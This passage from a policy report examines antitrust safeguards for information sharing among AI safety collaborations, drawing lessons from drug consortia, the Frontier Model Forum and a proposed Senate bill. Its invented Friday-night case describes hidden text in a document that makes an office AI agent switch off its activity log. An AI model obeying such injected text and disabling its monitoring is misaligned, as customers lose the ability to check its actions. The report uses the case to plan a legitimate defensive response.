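### The case for routine

The evidence so far may understate the value of routine safeguards, because studying only failures would make almost any safeguard look useless. Routine safeguards may work through habit. A scientist who has heard the rule repeatedly may stop before mentioning a trial date, or reply "We can't discuss that here" if a rival slips. Courts and researchers would not hear of either event, whereas a failure might lead to a large fine and a published decision.

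This argument has considerable merit. The car cases involve a handful of groups, while thousands of associations read out similar reminders and have never faced a case. Most scientists in a consortium also do not want to collude, but they need help recognising sensitive information. A routine can provide that help, even if it would never stop a determined cartel.

But the same argument could be made for any routine, including a useless one. There would also be no cases if nobody detected the breaches. And habits can encourage breaches, as in the recycling cartel, where members became used to correcting one another for competing.

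Successful prevention leaves evidence, such as counsel's edits to draft agendas and delegates' calls to lawyers to ask what they may say. If counsel has reviewed 200 sets of slides without changing any, the review is probably a formality, but removing unpublished trial dates from 12 of them would have prevented, or at least delayed, 12 disclosures.

Counting breaches would be a poor way to test a routine. If there were one breach in every thousand meetings, as assumed earlier, and a new reminder halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 meetings with the reminder and 47,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The IQ Consortium's working groups, meeting monthly, would take 87 years to hold that many.

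A consortium could measure more frequent events instead. It could introduce a project-specific reminder in a randomly chosen half of its working groups, then compare how many questions delegates in each half ask counsel over the next six months. It could also show delegates ten short remarks like those in the liver example and ask which they would stop. A better score would show that delegates recognise the problem, though not that they would interrupt a senior colleague. If they don't recognise the problem, the consortium has little reason to expect them to interrupt.

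### Rating the safeguards

In the table, "strong", "moderate" and "weak" describe how much a safeguard is likely to change what members do or help expose a breach. "Evidence" means that the rating rests mainly on a case or study already described. "Reasoning" means that it rests on how the safeguard ought to work. A case in which a safeguard failed shows only that it can fail.

| Safeguard | Mechanism | Evidence available | Known way of failing | Rating | Basis |
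|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred-topics list | Prevents careless remarks | Rules against price fixing are universal, yet seven generic drug makers admitted it | Members ignore it, or it omits technical subjects | Weak alone | Evidence |
| Permitted list | Prevents exchanges outside named categories | The DOJ accepted one in the 2020 antibody letter; nobody has published results | Categories are too broad | Moderate | Reasoning |
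| Review of agenda and slides | Prevents planned disclosures | No measured effect | Counsel sees only titles, or misses a restriction in a technical item | Moderate | Reasoning |
| Delegates without commercial roles | Prevents companies from using what delegates hear | No direct test | Substitutes attend, or engineers agree to limit a product | Moderate | Reasoning |
| Opening reminder | Prevents slips by setting a habit | No measured effect | Members stop listening | Weak | Reasoning |
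| Counsel with power to stop discussion | Prevents further disclosure and reveals the breach | No measured effect | Counsel speaks too late or is absent from dinner | Moderate | Reasoning |
| Minutes | Document; reveal only if an outsider reads them | Minutes in the recycling cartel mentioned the agreement | Nobody independent reads them | Weak as a constraint | Evidence |
| Intermediary | Prevents members from seeing raw data | The 2008 contract project kept contracts from rivals | Reports identify a company, or the intermediary helps members collude | Strong for planned data transfers | Evidence, mainly one project |
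| Government involvement | May reveal a breach | Official encouragement did not prevent the smog suit | Officials attend for the science or do not supervise | Weak unless antitrust staff take part | Evidence and reasoning |
| Objecting and leaving | Reveals and documents a breach | Courts give it legal weight; nobody has measured how often delegates do it | Delegates stay silent | Moderate | Reasoning |
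| Tracking contacts and auditing messages | Reveals contact outside meetings | The states' generic drug claims describe calls and texts; no test of company audits | Private phones and coded language | Moderate | Reasoning |
| Training and compliance programme | Prevents breaches if managers support it | Mixed survey results; training existed during the recycling cartel | It exists mainly on paper | Weak to moderate | Evidence |
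| Leniency | Reveals cartels by rewarding the first to report | Daimler, later Mercedes-Benz, reported both European car cartels | The report comes years after the harm began | Strong for revealing cartels | Evidence |

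## Which safeguards AI safety collaborations could adopt

The leading AI companies already share some safety findings under rules that resemble a drug consortium's list of permitted topics. Agendas sent out a week ahead are less useful to them, because an attack on their products can spread within hours. Some of them also want to agree to slow AI development, but a meeting protocol cannot make such an agreement lawful.

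### What AI companies already do together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that began work in 2023, deals with the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out the scope with the members' technical experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three categories:

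- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) adds that recipients may use shared information only for nine listed purposes, including fixing their own vulnerabilities, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. The drug companies in the 2020 antibody letter accepted similar limits on what information they exchanged and how they used it.

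The third category is the hardest to limit to safety information. If a company reports that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network, rivals learn about a danger and also how advanced the model is. The Forum's public descriptions do not specify whether members may name an unreleased model or give its test scores.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported, without giving figures, that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It credited the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" with ensuring antitrust compliance. The Forum does not appear to have published the information-sharing agreement or an antitrust policy, so outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer reads the messages, which employees receive them, or what happens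 if a member sends a release date.

Companies also work together directly, as in 2025, when OpenAI tested two Anthropic models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. The companies tested only public models. Felstead (2025) considers this a shortcoming in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US antitrust policy, because tests on unreleased models could catch problems earlier. But this restriction also made the exercise easier to defend, because neither company gained access to the other's future products.

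The companies have been more cautious about discussing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. US companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. To detect it, companies would need to compare suspicious accounts, network origins and patterns of use. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, as telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. One likely reason is that a joint response might involve agreeing which customers to refuse, which could look like a boycott.

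In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Two months later, Chris Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies could share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

His account is the most specific public evidence that antitrust law has kept AI companies from talking about a safety problem. But he heads a body that the companies support, and the *Just Security* article comes from lawyers who advised on a bill to change the law. They accept that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation.

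On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement announces no agreed pause in research and does not describe what the companies told each other or what antitrust precautions they took.

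### What transfers badly from drug research

AI has few leading companies, which makes combining their data much less useful as a safeguard. If two companies tell an intermediary how often a jailbreak works on their models, and it reports an average of 40 per cent, a company whose own figure is 10 per cent can work out that its rival's is 70. Removing names may not help either, since engineers can often recognise a rival's model from the way it answers.

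Capability results are also harder to separate from competition. Drug companies can often discuss a kidney test without revealing how their own drugs are doing, but a finding that a new model can attack computer networks unaided reveals both a hazard and what the product can do. Sharing the test is usually safer than sharing the results. Each company could run the test on its own models and give the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Meserole notes that many developers already have voluntary channels with it. Rivals would learn what to look for, but not how far ahead any company is. But they might not learn that everyone's models have the same problem.

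A two-week timetable for agendas is too slow when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. According to *Just Security*, the DOJ's business reviews and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months, and notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act rarely suits informal exchanges between researchers.

The delay in getting a business review letter may matter less than this suggests. Companies could ask the DOJ to review a standing protocol in advance instead of reviewing each exchange. The DOJ can also move quickly, as it did in 2020, although it was using a special pandemic procedure. When Felstead wrote in November 2025, no frontier AI company seemed to have asked for a letter. He suggests that companies may fear the DOJ would decline to state its intentions, leaving them less certain than before.

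AI also has no regulator with the FDA's role. A drug company generally cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed confidential evidence and approved it. For AI models, a 2026 executive order called only for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. The government has intervened in particular cases, for example by placing export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

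Without an approval step, each company decides for itself when a model is safe enough, and may fear that a rival will accept more risk. This gives the companies a reason to agree on a standard among themselves. An AI safety group could easily end up discussing whether its members' products should go on sale, a question that a drug consortium seldom has to decide.

### Sharing a finding and agreeing to wait

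Most exchanges of safety findings are probably lawful already. Felstead expects courts to judge them under the rule of reason and to uphold most of them, including joint testing and incident reporting. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the DOJ and FTC took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2014, when they considered properly structured exchanges of technical threat information "not likely to raise antitrust concerns".

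An agreement to delay a release is much riskier because it limits what competitors offer their customers. A court may treat it as illegal per se, even if the meeting had a careful agenda, a lawyer in the room and accurate minutes. The minutes would document the agreement, as they did for the European recycling cartel.

Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company and its rivals pause related work.

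| Version | How companies come to pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little antitrust concern, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | All promise one another to pause if any model fails | Considerable risk; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | May still work as a joint limit on output, though independent tests would help the defence |
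| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires it | No antitrust violation |

Unlike the intermediaries that handle drug companies' data, the shared auditor would carry out a joint restriction, so its independence would not remove the main antitrust problem.

A good safety reason may not justify a restriction on competition, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought this decision might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

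A favourable letter from the DOJ would not prevent private claimants from suing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on one such suit, alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

A company that thinks its model is too dangerous to release can still decide on its own to hold it back. It should write down its reasons before it hears what rivals plan to do, which might also have helped in the smog case. It can share the finding that worried it, so that each rival can decide for itself. If the companies believe only a joint delay would work, they can together ask Congress or a regulator to require one, because the law protects joint petitioning.

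### Proposals to change the law

Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation may already be lawful, but argues that uncertainty deters it. He suggests four remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act probably covers contracts for joint safety testing already, but not pauses, because it excludes most agreements that restrict what members supply. He would add a narrow exception for pauses that companies agree through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".
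- Congress could exempt exchanges about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- The DOJ and FTC could issue new guidance with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or state that they would apply the rule of reason.
- The DOJ could encourage AI companies to request business review letters.

Legislation would give the strongest protection, but Congress may not pass it. Guidance would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it, and private claimants could still sue. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

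In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a bill that follows the cybersecurity model. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) treats information sharing separately from agreed delays. Both may be used only to address listed security risks, including weapons development, theft or distillation by hostile states, and loss of human control over an AI system.

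Companies would not have to notify anyone about exchanges, but the bill's provision on exchanges does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or sharing price or cost information. Before a joint delay or limit, companies would have to send the DOJ a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. If it received information, it would also need "reasonable internal controls" to limit its use for other purposes. The bill does not define these controls, but drug consortia offer models such as access logs, named recipients and separation from commercial staff. Dated records of who received a finding and what they did with it would also help the company meet its burden of proof.

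The bill's limits on delays are loose. Companies could begin a delay the same day they file a notice, because the bill requires neither DOJ approval nor a waiting period. It also sets no maximum length. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, which would make it harder for customers and smaller rivals to challenge a restriction. The DOJ could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Requiring an end date and a short public summary would make abuse easier to detect, although the summary might have to omit details that could help an attacker.

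The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. The cybersecurity law that served as the model also has an uncertain future. In June, ArcaMax carried a news report that political objections had held up its long-term renewal.

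### Could an exemption shelter collusion?

Many people who follow competition policy distrust AI companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by the companies to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

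There are good reasons to be suspicious when companies agree to delay a model for safety. A contributor to the Chamber's survey pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A delay can also benefit the companies that agree to it, for example by giving one that has fallen behind time to catch up, or by sparing all of them the cost of the next model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay had prevented a disaster or mainly saved the companies money.

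Supporters of the bill reply that competition creates some of the danger. A company that spends an extra month testing may lose customers to one that does not. *Just Security* argues that the burden of proof, the notice to the DOJ and the possibility of an injunction make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident, because the DOJ would depend heavily on the companies' own account of a technical risk.

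The case for antitrust protection is stronger for exchanges of findings than for agreed delays. A warning about a jailbreak can make several products safer while leaving each company free to compete. An agreed delay is certain to reduce competition, and its safety benefit is often disputed. If a common delay is necessary, a public authority that can see every company's evidence is better placed to order it than the companies are to negotiate it. But waiting for such an authority is also risky, because none yet has the FDA's power over releases and a dangerous model could arrive before one does.

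### Adopt, adapt or leave

The table applies the drug consortia's safeguards to exchanges of AI safety findings. None of them would make an agreement to delay lawful.

| Safeguard | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | Adopt | The Forum already has three categories, but each needs specific fields so that "capabilities of concern" doesn't become a route for product news |
| Barred-topics list | Adapt | Replace drug targets and trial dates with release dates, training plans and computing capacity; keep prices and customers |
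| Review of agenda and slides | Adapt | Keep it for planned meetings, and have counsel approve a standard form for urgent exchanges |
| Opening reminder | Adapt | Put one sentence at the top of the form and the shared chat, where people will see it as they type |
| Delegates without commercial roles | Adapt | Send safety and security staff, but check whether they also help to train the next model |
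| Counsel with power to stop discussion | Adapt | Attend meetings about unreleased models, and stay on call for emergencies |
| Minutes | Adapt | Keep the messages themselves, and have an outside antitrust lawyer read a sample |
| Intermediary | Adopt | It can remove commercial details before rivals see them |
| Combined figures | Leave in most cases | With so few companies, members can work out one another's results |
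| Delay before sharing | Leave for vulnerabilities | An old warning protects nobody, though a delay still suits capability scores |
| Publication | Adapt | Publish after companies have fixed the flaw, so that the report doesn't help attackers |
| Officials in the room | Leave as an antitrust safeguard | They may improve the science, but their presence gives no immunity |
| Notification to the DOJ and FTC | Adopt for lasting projects | It can cap damages for a joint testing contract, but not for conduct outside the notice |
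| Business review letter | Adopt | The DOJ could review the whole protocol before an emergency |
| Objecting and leaving | Adopt | It works in a chat as well as a meeting, and leaves a clearer record there |
| Tracking contacts with rivals | Adopt | Researchers at a few companies often know one another and can talk privately |

A new collaboration should start with the permitted fields and the intermediary, because both can stop a disclosure before it reaches a rival. The reminder and the minutes take little effort, but the evidence from other industries does not support relying on them.

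The Forum could act as the intermediary, since it already runs a channel for its members. But its staff may hesitate to reject a member's message because the members support the Forum. An outside antitrust lawyer should be able to suspend the channel without the members' consent.

Sharing fixes only among the Forum's six members would also leave other companies' customers exposed, and an excluded developer might claim that its rivals had withheld something it needed to compete. *Just Security* points out that SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. It could go further and offer urgent fixes to any developer that accepts the same limits on their use.

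### A safety failure on a Friday night

In this invented case, companies A, B and C sell AI agents that carry out office tasks on customers' computers. On a Friday evening, an engineer at A discovers that hidden text in a document can make A's agent switch off its activity log, which customers use to check what the agent is doing. Attackers are already using the trick, and it may work on B's and C's agents.

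The companies set up a route for urgent messages months in advance. They may use it only if waiting until the next working day could expose people to serious harm, and only to share the fields that antitrust counsel has approved. Messages go through a duty officer at the intermediary, who works for none of the companies and can phone a lawyer at any hour.

| Permitted fields | Barred fields |
|---|---|
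| What the failure does and how to reproduce it | Release dates, including whether the failure will change one |
| Which released products it affects | Unreleased models and training plans |
| Whether attackers are using it | Names of customers, or how many have complained |
| A test that others can run on their own products | Scores on general capability tests |
| A fix, and any known side effects on safety | Prices, costs, or what the fix will do to sales |

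The exchange then runs as follows:

| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21.10 | A's engineer | Sends the form, adding that A "may have to push back the October launch" |
| 21.25 | Duty officer | Deletes the remark about the launch and forwards the rest to named security staff at B and C |
| 22.05 | C's engineer | Asks whether the trick works if the log is on a separate server; the officer forwards the question |
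| 22.20 | C's engineer | Asks whether A will withdraw its agent; the officer refuses to forward the question |
| 22.40 | B's engineer | Replies that B's agent has the flaw, but that "the model we finish training in March" does not; the officer misses the last part and forwards it |
| Saturday 01.30 | B's managers | Decide to install the fix and keep the agent running, and record their reasons |
| Monday | Antitrust counsel | Reads every message, finds B's disclosure and phones each company's lawyer |

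Counsel reviews the message too late to keep B's training date from its rivals, but she can still ask A and C to keep anyone who saw the date out of decisions about their own release dates. She also changes the form so that engineers can select affected products only from a list of released ones. If the officer had held every message for a lawyer to review, B's date might have stayed secret, but the agents would have remained exposed for longer.

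The intermediary's record reads:

> "A reported that attackers were using hidden text to disable its agent's activity log. B and C received a test and a temporary fix. The duty officer removed one remark about A's business and declined to forward one question about A's plans. One forwarded reply contained information about B's unreleased product. Counsel found this on Monday and contacted each company separately. The intermediary will offer the fix to other developers."

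Counsel keeps the original messages in a restricted file and checks how often companies use the urgent route. Companies that use it every week for problems that could have waited until morning are avoiding review.

On Saturday morning A's chief executive phones her counterparts at B and C and proposes that all three suspend their agents until Wednesday. Doing so might protect customers, but it would be an agreement between competitors to stop supplying a product, which the urgent route doesn't cover. B's chief executive replies that B will decide alone, ends the call and tells B's lawyer. B can show it had already made its decision at 01.30. C's chief executive also refuses to discuss the proposal, and C later suspends its agent because its own tests show the fix doesn't work there.

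If the companies thought customers would be safe only if all three agents stopped at once, they could give the government the evidence and ask it to order a suspension. Under the Senate bill, they could instead notify the DOJ and then agree to suspend the agents, because the failure reduces users' ability to monitor an AI system, which is one of the listed risks. If anyone sued, they would still have to prove in court that they had agreed to the suspension for safety.
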